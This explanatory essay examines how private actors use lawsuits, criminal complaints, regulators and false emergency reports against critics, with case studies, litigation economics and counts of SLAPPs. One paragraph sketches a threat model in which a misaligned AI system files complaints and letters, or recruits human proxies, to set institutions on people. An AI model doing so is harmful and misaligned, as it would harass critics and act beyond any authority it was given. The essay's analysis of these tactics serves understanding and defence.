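# How private actors turn courts, regulators and police against their critics, and what this suggests about AI

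## What it means to turn an institution against a critic

Courts, prosecutors, regulators and emergency services act on requests from the public. A private person or a company cannot fine, search or jail anybody, but either can start a procedure in which officials may, and the procedure can do its subject a lot of harm even if officials take no action in the end. Some people use this against their critics. They sue for libel, file criminal complaints, report the critic to a licensing body or, in the most dangerous version, phone in a false emergency so that armed police go to the critic's home.

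Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who wrote about corruption, had 43 civil and five criminal libel suits open against her when a car bomb killed her in October 2017, according to the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Defence against frivolous and vexatious libel suits*. Byline Times (2019) counted 42 civil suits. The property company db Group and its owner, Silvio Debono, filed 19 of the suits on a single day in March 2017, after she wrote about the company's purchase of public land, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Daphne Caruana Galizia*. Maltese law let them file a separate case for each article or comment. In February 2017, the economy minister and an aide used court warrants to freeze close to €50,000 of her assets over a story that they had visited a brothel on an official trip. Pilatus Bank sued her in Arizona for $40 million, in a case she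 never learned of. The bank had also threatened other Maltese outlets, which changed or deleted their stories.

The litigation continued after her death. Maltese law lets a plaintiff pursue a civil suit against a dead defendant's estate, and in September 2019 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner wrote that about 30 claims were continuing against her family (Euronews, 2019). Five remained by May 2021. None of this shows that anyone who sued her was involved in the murder, but the case drew attention to the use of legal threats against journalists. Flutura Kusari, a lawyer who helped start the European campaign against such suits, told Columbia Global Freedom of Expression that before the murder international organisations did not know that these threats were making stories disappear.

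### Lawfare and SLAPPs

Lawfare is one of two terms that cover most of this ground. It means using legal procedures to harm an opponent, whatever the merits of the claim. Dunlap (2009), in *Lawfare*, traces the word's current use to an essay he wrote in 2001 as a US Air Force lawyer, where it meant "the use of law as a weapon of war". He intended a neutral label that would get officers to take law seriously in their planning. By 2010 commentators mostly used it to criticize people who brought international law cases against states. *Is Lawfare Worth Defining?* (Scharf and Andersen, 2010) reports on a meeting of about two dozen experts who could not agree on what the word should mean. One of them found its military implications "shocking in a civilian context".

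That objection has some force, since the word makes it tempting for anyone being sued to call the lawsuit an attack. In private disputes, the word is useful only if it describes how someone uses a procedure and leaves open whether their claim has merit.

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a narrower category, limited to suits whose main aim is to punish or stop speech on a public matter. George Pring, a law professor, and Penelope Canan, a sociologist, coined the term at the University of Denver in the 1980s, after they noticed how often environmental campaigners were being sued for large damages. *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation* (Canan and Pring, 1988) uses a working definition of a SLAPP as a civil claim for money, filed against people or groups outside government, over something they said to officials or voters on an issue of public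 significance.

That definition does not mention motive, which Merriam and Benson wanted to add in *Identifying and Beating a Strategic Lawsuit Against Public Participation*. They said a SLAPP must also lack merit and have an ulterior political or economic purpose, though they conceded that this was the main difficulty in identifying one. The Council of Europe's *Countering the Use of Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation (SLAPPs)* (2024) also includes purpose in its definition, which is broader in other respects. It counts threats alone, as well as criminal and administrative actions, if someone uses them to harass or intimidate.

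### What Pring and Canan found

Their first study covered 100 cases from 26 US states and the District of Columbia, in which 397 people or bodies sued 772 defendants. The plaintiffs asked for between $10,000 and $100 million, and $7.4 million on average. Defendants won four-fifths of the finished cases, but it took an average of 32 months. By 1989 the collection had grown to 228 cases, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, in *SLAPPs*. Merriam and Benson cite similar figures from the pair for that year: an average demand of $9 million, 36 months to win, and a 77% success rate for defendants.

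Pring and Canan found the cases behind these numbers through a small random sample of records from six trial courts, a postal survey of 975 public interest groups, searches of legal literature, and publicity for the project itself. The cases from legal searches had lasted almost two years longer than the others, so the average length depends a good deal on where one looks. By the time of *Political Claims, Legal Derailment, and the Context of Disputes* (1990), Canan, Satterfield and colleagues had 241 cases. They warned that these might not be representative because nobody can know the full population, and disputes that ended when a threatening letter frightened its recipient would leave no court file.

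The researchers, Pring and Canan, were also campaigners. Milner (1997), in *Decentering the First Amendment*, pointed out that Pring had served as an expert witness on the chilling effect of these suits (the lawful speech people give up for fear of legal trouble) and that Canan had been threatened with one herself. Milner shared their policy view but thought their language demonised the people who sued.

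The defendants' success rate seems the most reliable of the findings. The four-part definition did not require a suit to be weak, so the high rate of failure does not follow from how the researchers chose their cases. Adding Merriam and Benson's extra condition would make the finding nearly circular. They mention another lawyer who put the defendants' success rate at 100%, and they suspect the gap came from differences over which suits to count.

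Most of the plaintiffs Pring and Canan found were local people protecting a business or an occupation, such as developers, property owners, police officers and alleged polluters. This surprised them, because they had expected to find the powerful suing the weak. In *SLAPPing Back for Democracy* (Multinational Monitor, 1998), Pring described these plaintiffs as "little frogs in little puddles" who typically sued because they were losing the political argument.

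The side that won in court did not always win the political dispute behind the lawsuit. Canan and colleagues interviewed 93 people involved in eleven such disputes. Defendants won the lawsuit in six, but in three of those six the side that had sued still won the political dispute. In another case, about teaching in public schools, the defendants' insurer settled with the teacher who had sued, but the defendants prevailed on the political question. Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show that the lawsuits caused any of these outcomes, but they do show that how often defendants win in court is a poor measure of harm.

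To study the chilling effect directly, Canan and Pring then surveyed four groups, which they describe in *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation (SLAPPs), 1987-1990* (2005): 50 people who had filed these lawsuits, 104 people they had sued, 56 who had spoken out in the same disputes without being sued, and 58 active citizens who had never heard of SLAPPs. This was also a convenience sample.

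### Four steps that the methods share

Lawsuits are only one way to turn an institution against a critic. The others look quite different, but each involves an instigator (the private person, company or group that sets the institution on the critic) and a target (the critic). Each also follows the same four steps, which are easy to see in a case that Merriam and Benson describe.

In October 1988 Rick Welker of Enfield, Connecticut, complained to a state commission that his town had approved more than 300 new housing units in a closed session. The state overturned the approval, and in June 1989 the developer sued Welker.

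1. **An accusation enters at an entry point**, the place where an outsider can start an official procedure, such as a court registry, a complaint form or an emergency line. It has to arrive in a form that the institution handles. The developer's grievance was about a lost planning approval, but the suit alleged wrongful interference with business and slander of title. Canan and Pring found this translation throughout their sample, with zoning quarrels reappearing as libel.
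2. **The institution responds, because it must or because it chooses to.** A court has to open a case when a claim meets the formal requirements. Regulators and prosecutors usually have more discretion. An emergency dispatcher who hears of a shooting has very little.
3. **The response costs the target something before anyone has judged the truth.** This process cost can be money, time or distress. The developer and his lawyer missed the first hearing and the court dismissed the case, then reopened it when the developer said that he had received no notice. Welker had to go on defending himself. In Malta the pressure to respond is stronger still, since a libel defendant carries the burden of proof and loses by default if she does not answer.
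4. **Someone may or may not correct the error and punish it.** The court dismissed the suit again in February 1992, and the developer's appeal failed that December, three and a half years after he first sued. Welker told Merriam and Benson that he was now much less likely to speak out on almost any issue.

The methods differ in what they require of the instigator and how much damage they can do. The entries below describe typical cases, and details vary by country.

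| Method | Cost to the instigator | Speed | Proof needed at entry | Worst harm to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Court fee, usually a lawyer, and in some places the winner's costs | A threat works at once; a case takes months or years | None, if the facts alleged would support a legal claim | Ruinous legal bills or damages |
| Criminal complaint | Often nothing, though a knowing lie can be a crime | Days to years | A statement to police or prosecutors; often more for a private prosecution, where the accuser brings the case | Arrest and prison |
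| Regulatory tip-off | Usually nothing, and often no need to give a name | Weeks to years | An allegation that falls within the regulator's remit | Loss of a licence or livelihood |
| Swatting (a false emergency report meant to send armed police to an address) | A phone call, and prison if police trace the caller | Minutes | A believable story | Death |

It is easiest to get an institution to act where delay would be most dangerous. A dispatcher who asked for evidence would leave real victims waiting, so dispatchers send armed police on a stranger's word. Courts can move more slowly, and a plaintiff has to give a name, which exposes him to publicity and a countersuit. The expense of starting a case follows this pattern less closely. According to Byline Times, a criminal defamation report in Malta cost the person filing it nothing, while the defendant faced heavy expense. Such a report suited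 someone with little money who wanted a critic punished better than a civil suit did.

### Repression, abuse and honest complaint

When a government represses its critics, officials choose whom to pursue. In private lawfare, an outsider chooses the target and officials handle the case, perhaps in good faith. The Maltese case has elements of both. Caruana Galizia's opponents included the prime minister, several ministers and the leader of the opposition, and current or former officials and their associates brought all five of the suits that remained in 2021. Canan and Pring's sample also includes state and local governments as plaintiffs. A minister who sues for libel goes through the same registry as a hotelier, but the judge and the police know he is a minister. Debono's 19 suits are therefore better evidence of what a person without public office can do.

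Honest and abusive complaints are hard to tell apart because they look alike on paper. Many of the defendants in Canan and Pring's sample had themselves reported violations of law, lodged formal protests or gone to court. A factory owner sees the neighbour who calls the environmental agency as the one turning an institution against someone.

The Petition Clause of the First Amendment protects that neighbour's right to ask the government to act, even if the neighbour is wrong. Pring cited a Supreme Court case between two billboard companies as holding that the protection applies whatever the petitioner's motive and whether or not they acted in good faith. Milner noted that Pring and Canan read the clause as covering people who say false things. Such broad protection makes sense because people who could be penalised for a mistaken report would report only what they could already prove, and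 many frauds and hazards come to light through suspicions that nobody could prove at the start. But American courts also treat a lawsuit as a form of petition, at least when it has some basis, so the developer who sues the neighbour can appeal to the same right.

In principle, motive would separate the two. Canan and Pring mention a developer who wanted homeowners to learn that "there is a price to signing a referendum petition". Few instigators are so frank, and many have mixed motives, such as wanting both to restore their reputation and to make their critic suffer. European institutions have tried to avoid this problem by looking at conduct. The Council of Europe lists ten warning signs, including excessive demands, tactics that drive up the other side's costs, suits against an individual when an organisation was responsible, and several actions over the same facts. The more of these signs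 a case shows, the more likely it is to be a SLAPP. Debono's suits show at least the last one, whatever he felt about the articles.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) puts more weight on merit. A claim can be abusive only if it is at least partly unfounded, for instance when someone demands a huge sum for a trivial wrong. This protects access to the courts but leaves a gap. If a company combs through a critic's accounts, finds a genuine error and reports it out of spite, that is lawfare because the company is using a legal procedure to hurt an opponent, but checking the report's accuracy won't reveal this.

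People who study misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, care about these cases because the instigator needs little power of their own. Debono commanded no police or judges. Most entry points take words, so an AI system that can write letters, fill in forms and send email could in principle reach many of them. Where a procedure demands a signature or a sworn statement, the system could look for a human proxy to take that step. Much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns systems that seize weapons or infrastructure, and private lawfare requires neither. The comparison is weakest when it comes to what deters the instigator. A property developer who sues his neighbours pays a lawyer, risks a countersuit and must still live in the town. Such burdens may restrain an AI system far less, or fall on somebody else.

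## Why a lawsuit that will fail can still silence someone

The plaintiffs in Pring and Canan's collection mostly lost in court, but sometimes got what they wanted anyway. This is puzzling because if a plaintiff would lose money by going to trial, the critic should be able to ignore his threat and wait for him to give up. Economists have been trying to explain such cases, which they call nuisance suits, since the 1980s, and a few have adapted the models to SLAPPs.

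### The sums on each side

The models need four quantities: the plaintiff's chance of winning (p), the damages he would win (J), and the legal costs of the plaintiff and the defendant (c_p and c_d). If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States, a plaintiff who goes to trial expects to gain

pJ − c_p

and a target who fights expects to lose

pJ + c_d.

Suppose a property developer demands $1 million from a blogger. He has a 2% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $200,000. His claim is worth $20,000 on average, so he expects to lose $180,000 by going to trial, while she expects to lose $220,000.

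Rasmusen (1996), in *Nuisance Suits*, calls it a misconception that the developer has a hold over the blogger simply because she would lose more than he would. If she knows the numbers, the size of her legal bill is irrelevant, because he would drop the case before spending $200,000 on a claim worth $20,000. His threat works only if he has a reason to go on or she has a reason to think he might.

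### Suing for a settlement

One explanation is that the defendant often has to spend money first. Filing a claim is cheap, and a defendant who does not answer it loses by default, however weak it is. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives an example in which filing costs $25 and a defence costs $200. A trial would cost the plaintiff another $100 for a 1% chance of winning $1,000, so he would never go to trial. But the defendant loses $1,000 if she ignores the claim, and spends $200 if she answers it, even though he then withdraws. She is therefore better off paying him $180 if he offers to settle for that amount.

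In general, a plaintiff who would not go to trial can extract the cost of the defence or the amount claimed, whichever is smaller, and profits from filing if it costs less than that. A plaintiff who would go to trial can also ask for the expected judgment, pJ, as long as the total does not exceed the amount claimed.

By this reasoning the blogger would pay up to $200,000, but only if she had to spend all of it before the developer spent anything beyond his filing fee. That is rare. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, points out that a defendant often has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too. If the blogger can answer the complaint for $10,000, then $10,000 is about the most the developer can get out of her this way.

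Bebchuk's own explanation is that the defendant cannot see how badly the plaintiff was hurt or what the case costs him, so she cannot tell a bluffer from someone who will go to trial. An offer is wasted on a bluffer but may avoid a trial against a plaintiff who would go through with one. In his model, she is more likely to offer something, and offers more, when a trial would be expensive for either side. When she thinks more plaintiffs are bluffing, she offers less, and plaintiffs with good claims end up at trial more often.

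In Rasmusen's simpler version, if there is some chance that the plaintiff will go to trial whatever it costs him, the defendant should pay up to that chance multiplied by her own trial costs to settle. A blogger who puts the chance at one in four should pay up to $55,000. There is some evidence that plaintiffs do persist. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2022), plaintiffs dropped money-losing suits only three-quarters of the time, though in theory they should always have dropped them. The experiment is a poor guide to how often a real developer would persist, but it suggests that a target cannot rely on her opponent to drop a suit just because it would lose him money.

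Bebchuk's 1996 paper, *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, offers another explanation, based on legal costs being spread over time. Suppose a claim is worth 100 on average and litigating it costs each side 140. The plaintiff would not sue if he had to pay everything at once. But if the costs come in two stages of 70, he will continue after the first stage, because he can then pursue a claim worth 100 by spending another 70. At that point a trial would leave him 30 better off and the defendant 170 worse off, so if they split the difference they settle at 100. That more than covers the first 70, so the threat is credible from the start.

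By the same logic, the developer could hope to settle for about the $20,000 his claim is worth if his $200,000 in costs were divided into more than ten equal stages. The last stage would then cost him less than the claim is worth. Bebchuk's follow-up paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility*, finds that dividing the costs into more stages can help a plaintiff and never hurts him.

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, argue that Bebchuk's result depends on an unrealistic assumption that at each stage one side, chosen at random, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In reality the defendant can answer any demand with a counter-offer of 30, which is all that the plaintiff would gain by continuing. He then has no reason to continue, so she has no reason to pay more. Because 30 does not cover the first 70 of his costs, he should never have sued. They add that defendants,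 like plaintiffs, can spread out the cost of a case that would be too expensive to pay for all at once.

This argument does not settle the question in the defendant's favour, because it assumes that she knows the plaintiff's costs and will not be frightened into giving in.

 

Few people who get a lawyer's letter know the other side's budget or the theory of bargaining. The plaintiff may also expect his case to improve, because information that arrives during it may turn a bad claim into a good one. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) lists this among the reasons why plaintiffs extract settlements with money-losing suits.

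### What silence is worth

In all these models the plaintiff wants money. Someone who sues a critic often wants an article deleted or a campaign stopped. Let B stand for everything he gains besides the award: the target's silence, the expense she suffers, and the fear of onlookers, meaning other critics who see what happens to her. He will then go to trial if

pJ + B > c_p.

The developer's threat is therefore credible only if B exceeds $180,000, in which case he would gain by suing. The blogger expects to lose $220,000 by fighting, so she gives in if retracting would be less bad for her than losing that much, including the damage to her reputation and conscience. Few blog posts are worth $220,000 to the people who write them. The merits of the claim hardly matter, because she would expect to lose $200,000 even if the developer had no chance of winning.

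Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, defines B in property disputes as the value of the project multiplied by the increase in its chance of approval if the developer sues. One of his examples is a Canadian case in which a developer sued a conservation group, the Pointes Protection Association, over a project of 91 lots worth more than 35 million Canadian dollars. If a tenth of that were profit, a suit with a net cost of 180,000 dollars would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by just over five percentage points.

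In Schaufele's model, the conservation group protests if the expected benefit of stopping the project exceeds the damages and legal costs it expects to pay. If suing isn't worthwhile for the developer, the group protests freely. If the developer would sue, the group protests and gets sued when it cares enough about the land to accept those costs. Otherwise it stays silent, and no suit is filed.

Schaufele concludes that SLAPPs are a narrower class than campaigners think. He counts only suits that would lose money on the legal claim alone but make money once the outside project is included. This definition excludes ordinary libel claims, but it also excludes strong claims brought mainly to silence a critic. His model also assumes that suing never reduces the chance of approval. In practice, a lawsuit can draw attention to the criticism the plaintiff wants people to forget, in which case B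 may be negative.

Some plaintiffs sue just to make the other side suffer, which Rasmusen calls a grudge suit. *Spite in Litigation* (Mill and Stäbler, 2023) reports an experiment in which more spiteful participants spent more on litigation and demanded more to settle. For such a plaintiff, the target's legal bill is part of B, so the suit becomes more attractive the more the target has to spend.

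### When the loser pays

Fee-shifting, a rule that makes the losing side pay some or all of the winner's legal costs, changes these sums a good deal. If the loser pays everything, the plaintiff expects

pJ − (1 − p)(c_p + c_d)

and the target expects to lose

p(J + c_p + c_d).

The table applies this to the developer and the blogger. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the winner recovers 60% of their costs.

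| Rule | Developer expects to lose | Blogger expects to lose by fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| Loser pays all costs | $372,000 | $28,000 |
| Loser pays 60% of the winner's costs | $295,200 | $104,800 |

Under full fee-shifting, the developer needs a B of more than $372,000, and the blogger has much less reason to give in. Rosenberg and Shavell go further and predict that nuisance suits would disappear. If the plaintiff is going to withdraw, the defendant recovers everything she spends on answering him, so she has no reason to pay him off.

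SLAPPs still persist in Britain and much of Europe. Rosenberg and Shavell note that winners in the UK do not usually recover all their costs, and a partial refund leaves the blogger with a substantial expected loss, as the last row shows. She also has to raise the $200,000 first and may wait years to get any of it back. If she cannot raise it, she loses by default and gets no refund. In their model, she is then like a defendant with infinite defence costs, and the developer can demand up to the full $1 million under either rule.

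She also faces a risk that the average doesn't show. Her average loss of $28,000 under full fee-shifting combines a 98% chance of paying nothing with a 2% chance of paying $1.4 million, which could make her lose her home. Rosenberg and Shavell assume for simplicity that people care only about averages. That assumption matters little in their model, where the plaintiff with a weak case withdraws, but it matters more here because a developer with a large enough B will not withdraw.

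Fee-shifting helps a target only if her opponent is fairly unlikely to win. The break-even probability is c_d / (c_p + c_d), where c_d is her legal costs and c_p is her opponent's. This is 50% when both sides spend the same, but 25% if the developer spends $600,000 against her $200,000. If his chance of winning is higher than that, she would be better off if each side paid its own costs. A rich plaintiff can therefore threaten a target just by hiring expensive lawyers, especially where, as in Malta, a libel defendant has to prove her case.

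The rule can also deter people with good claims. Bebchuk and Chang (1996) argue in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that neither the American nor the British rule leads people to make the right decisions about suing when the outcome is uncertain. People may bring frivolous suits when legal costs are small relative to the stakes, and may fail to bring good ones when those costs are large. Rosenberg and Shavell also warned against reading their result as a recommendation of the British system. Laws that let courts dismiss abusive suits early instead try to keep c_d small.

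### When somebody else pays

A plaintiff whose costs are paid by an outsider can sue whenever he expects to gain anything, so the funder decides whether the case goes ahead. A commercial funder wants a share of the award that exceeds its outlay, so it would turn the developer down, because even his full claim is worth only $20,000. But a funder with a grudge has a B of his own, and can rationally pay for a case that any investor would reject.

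The best-known example, the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against Gawker Media, involved a much stronger claim. In 2007 a blog owned by Gawker published an article saying that Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, was gay. Five years later Gawker posted part of a secretly recorded sex tape of Hogan, who sued for invasion of privacy. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded him $140 million. Two months later Thiel told the New York Times that he had spent about $10 million on Hogan's case and others against the company. He had paid lawyers to look for people with claims against Gawker, and described his purpose as "specific deterrence". Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June, and its main site closed in August.

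Outside money can also change how a plaintiff conducts a case. Hogan's lawyers dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have had to cover. They may have had tactical reasons, but the choice made more sense for a backer who wanted the company itself to bear the loss than for a plaintiff who wanted only to be paid. In November 2016 Gawker settled with Hogan for $31 million and with two other clients of the same lawyer, and removed three articles. Its founder, Nick Denton, wrote that he had expected to do well on appeal but that an all-out legal war with Thiel would have cost too much.

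Thiel's defenders can point out that Hogan won, and that a jury found Gawker had seriously violated his privacy. Thiel argued that even a millionaire like Hogan could not have afforded to take the case that far alone. Paying for other people's lawsuits also has a respectable history. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People supported many of the suits that ended legal segregation in the United States, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protected this work.

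Critics object to the funder's secrecy and motive. Gawker spent years defending itself without knowing who was paying for the case, so it could not judge what the other side would accept or how long it could keep going. A billionaire can also back one case after another until one succeeds, punishing a publisher for an article he could never have sued over himself. The objection to secrecy seems stronger. A ban on outside funding would have left Hogan without his backer. If he had instead been required to name his funder, he could still have sued, and Gawker would have known whom it was fighting, though the verdict might have been the same.

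### A reputation for suing

The deterrence Thiel talked about is the part of B that can grow with each case. Suppose ten bloggers are writing about the developer, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that he would carry out a threat to sue. Each faces an expected cost of $22,000, and most may decide to keep publishing. He takes one of them to trial and loses $180,000. If the other nine now put the chance at 50%, their expected cost rises to $110,000 each. If each blogger's silence is worth $30,000 to him, he comes out ahead once seven of them give in after receiving only a threatening letter.

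According to Rasmusen, this strategy requires a plaintiff who expects more disputes in future and is willing to take a loss on the present one. It also helps if people think there is even a small chance that he is irrational and will sue whatever it costs. A calculating plaintiff can then act as an irrational one would, and people who cannot tell the difference have to treat him as irrational.

People who frequently sue may also pay less for each case. A company with salaried lawyers has already paid for their time, as Rasmusen points out, though it saves money only if they have no more valuable work to do. Bebchuk and Klement mention retainers, which can have a similar effect. Software that drafts court papers could reduce the cost further.

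Economists disagree about whether banning SLAPPs would be efficient. Schaufele describes earlier models in which a suit matters mainly because it reveals what kind of opponent someone is, a signal that a ban would remove. Settle and Shogren (2001), in *Environmental conflicts with SLAPP reputations*, added reputation to such a model and found that a ban increases efficiency only under restrictive assumptions. One is that firms do not use SLAPPs to build a reputation, though they concede that this is why firms use them. They acknowledge that a ban might still help by limiting the speech lost while a firm builds its reputation.

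Targets can build reputations too. Rosenberg and Shavell note that a defendant who expects many suits may refuse to settle one, at some expense, to discourage the rest. A defendant can also spread the cost of a defence across related claims. In their example, a defendant facing 1,000 suits spends $20,000 on the facts common to all of them and $50 on each one separately, so each costs $70 to fight. A large newspaper may be able to do something similar, but a blogger who is sued once has no other suits to spread the cost across and no later case in which a reputation for toughness would help her.

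## How lawsuits against critics are brought and run

A person who wants to silence a critic through the courts has to decide whom to sue, where, for what, and what to demand before trial. Each decision can raise the target's costs without making the claim stronger.

### Letters, defendants and claims

Most of these disputes begin with a lawyer's letter demanding that the critic delete or retract something by a certain date, and many end there. According to CASE's *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024), such letters routinely forbid the recipient to publish or discuss the threat. (CASE, the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, is an alliance of more than 110 organisations that campaigns for laws against these suits.) Recipients who have no lawyer may not know that such a letter is not a court order.

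If the critic doesn't give in, the instigator has to choose whom to sue, which for a newspaper article usually means the reporter, the editor or the publisher. Most of the lawsuits CASE has collected are against individuals, and journalists sued in their own names are the most common defendants, ahead of media outlets, editors, activists and campaign groups. A publisher is more likely than a reporter to have lawyers and insurance. A reporter sued personally may have to worry about her savings and home, and about whether her employer will support her.

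Most of the cases CASE recorded between 2010 and 2023 relied on laws against defamation or insult. Civil suits made up 64.3% of the cases, criminal cases 21.7% and injunctions 5.8%. But defamation law has well-developed defences, such as truth. SafeJournalists' *2025 Report*, which summarises the next edition of CASE's study, describes plaintiffs turning to data protection and intellectual property law to avoid the defences that protect public-interest reporting. A privacy claim can succeed even if the article is entirely accurate.

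Other claims let plaintiffs sue more people. A conspiracy claim can cover people who did nothing harmful themselves but allegedly agreed to a plan with those who did. In the United States, a plaintiff can also use the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written for organised crime, which triples the damages. A company suing under RICO can call a campaign group a criminal enterprise in a public court filing, and American law generally protects statements in such filings from libel suits.

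The plaintiff also chooses how much to claim. A Bulgarian insurance company sued the news outlet Mediapool for about €500,000, enough to bankrupt it, according to a press freedom group that CASE cites. Small claims can do damage too. CASE notes that in Britain an order to pay the other side's legal costs can be a bigger threat than damages, so a suit for one euro may still be a SLAPP. In Croatia, the journalists' association has reported at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets, for a total of more than €3.1 million, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. The average is about €4,500 per suit, which a defendant could easily spend on her defence.

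### A hundred small courts

Plaintiffs can sometimes choose between courts in different countries. CASE gives the example of a Romanian journalist sued in London. Such cases get a lot of attention, but on the narrowest definition, only 8.5% of CASE's cases from 2010 to 2024 crossed a border. In a large country, a plaintiff can use distance against a critic without going abroad.

In December 2007 Elvira Lobato, a reporter at the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, published an article about the business empire linked to the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, a large evangelical church. Over the following months, pastors and other members of the church filed more than 100 suits against her or the newspaper, many in small towns far apart. The article had not mentioned the plaintiffs, who said it had offended them as believers. Many of the complaints used nearly identical wording. The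 church denied organising the suits.

The plaintiffs used small-claims courts, which Brazil set up so that ordinary people could sue over modest sums without paying fees or hiring a lawyer. These courts expect both parties to appear in person, and a defendant who misses a hearing can lose by default. Lobato could not be in several towns on the same day, so the newspaper had to send lawyers and representatives around the country. Each judge saw one small claim by one offended believer, which would have looked harmless.

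When plaintiffs file their suits in courts in different places, a defendant saves much less by reusing one defence, because she has to pay for travel and a hearing each time. The plaintiffs share their own costs, and each only has to go to the local courthouse.

Judges rejected the claims, and some penalised the plaintiffs for suing in bad faith. Other pastors still used the same method. After the writer João Paulo Cuenca insulted the church and Brazil's president in a 2020 tweet, pastors filed more than 100 suits against him across the country.

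In May 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled on two cases that journalists' associations had filed over judicial harassment. It defined this as filing numerous suits over the same facts in different districts, with the intent or effect of intimidating a journalist or news organisation or making their defence difficult or excessively expensive. A target can now ask for all the suits to be moved to the court where she lives. The court also held that journalists and news organisations are liable only if they clearly acted with intent or gross negligence.

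Because of the words "or the effect", the target does not have to prove that somebody coordinated the suits. Lobato would have found that very hard, even with copies of the matching complaints. But the ruling on harassment helps only people who have already been sued many times. A critic who faces one expensive suit may still benefit from the stricter test for liability.

### Orders before trial

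A plaintiff can ask for an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The judge has to decide on incomplete evidence, so a weak claim can succeed at this stage and fail later. If the order delays a news story by a few months, that may be all the plaintiff needs.

In November 2023 Reuters published an investigation into Appin, an Indian company that began by teaching cybersecurity. Reuters reported that Appin had become a hacking business whose clients paid it to break into the email of executives, politicians and others around the world. Lawyers for Rajat Khare, one of Appin's founders, denied that he had been involved in illegal hacking. The Association of Appin Training Centers sued Reuters in a Delhi district court, which in December ordered the agency to take the article down temporarily. Reuters removed it worldwide but said it stood by its reporting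 and would appeal.

The order was addressed to Reuters, but the association's representatives also used it to pressure other publishers that had written about the investigation. Some removed or edited their articles. Techdirt, a technology blog, and MuckRock, a site that publishes government records, refused, with help from lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In October 2024 the Delhi court lifted the injunction and Reuters put the article back online. By then the article had been offline for more than ten months, and the association had not had to prove at trial that anything in it was false.

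Reuters could not simply ignore an Indian judge because it has a large operation in India, but Techdirt has no such operation and could ignore the order. In practice, such an injunction affects publishers who have something to lose in the court's country, and publishers elsewhere who are unsure whether it applies to them. Small publishers may find it cheaper to delete an article than to pay a lawyer to confirm that they can keep it.

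### Discovery against people who were not sued

If a case survives its early stages, it enters discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other and from third parties. American lawyers can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without asking a judge first. A recipient who objects to handing over documents does not have to produce them unless the other side persuades a judge to order it. But she still has to read the demand, preserve her records and probably hire a lawyer, even though nobody has accused her of anything.

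In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company over its plans to change its nonprofit structure, and OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of harassment. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas in connection with the case.

One of them was Encode, a group with three full-time employees that works on AI policy. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Some of the requests concerned a state AI safety bill that Encode had been supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his communications with journalists, congressional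 offices and others about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the lawsuit and should have expected questions. He said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was coordinating with them. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about money. It may have suspected that the groups had a hidden backer, as Hulk Hogan had when he sued Gawker. If Musk had been running a campaign against the company through nonprofits, that would have been relevant to its countersuit. The questions about the state bill are harder to justify. Unless a group's messages to legislators mention Musk, they reveal little about who funds it, but they would be useful to a company with an interest in the bill.

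By Calvin's account, Encode sent written objections and OpenAI did not respond to them, so by October 2025 no judge had needed to decide whether the requests to Encode were proper. He also said that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct in discovery more generally. Encode did not hand over its messages, but it spent time and legal effort on a case to which it was not a party. Some people at OpenAI were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

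OpenAI's countersuit against Musk shows that a lawsuit between two powerful parties can give one of them a way to question smaller critics, who would not appear in any count of people sued for their speech. This does not make the countersuit a SLAPP, because Musk is the richest man in the world and he sued first.

### Who counts SLAPPs, and how

CASE has documented 1,303 SLAPPs in 43 European countries between 2010 and 2024, of which 167 were filed in 2024. Businesses and businesspeople brought 45.2% of the cases filed in 2023, and politicians brought 35.5%. Of that year's cases, 36.1% concerned corruption and 16.3% concerned the environment. First Amendment Watch, a project at New York University, counted 500 cases in the United States in 2024. The two 2024 totals are not directly comparable, because each depends on what the people counting can find and what they choose to include.

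CASE finds cases through snowball sampling, in which its members, journalists and lawyers pass on the cases they know about. Some targets also get in touch themselves. Researchers then compare each case with a checklist of typical features. CASE says that calling a case a SLAPP is "a value judgement", because an improper purpose has to be inferred from the circumstances. The people who make the judgement also campaign against SLAPPs, and the targets who contact them have an interest in having their cases called SLAPPs. Researchers also read court judgments and press reports, but a plaintiff who believes he sued honestly to clear his name has no obvious way to object.

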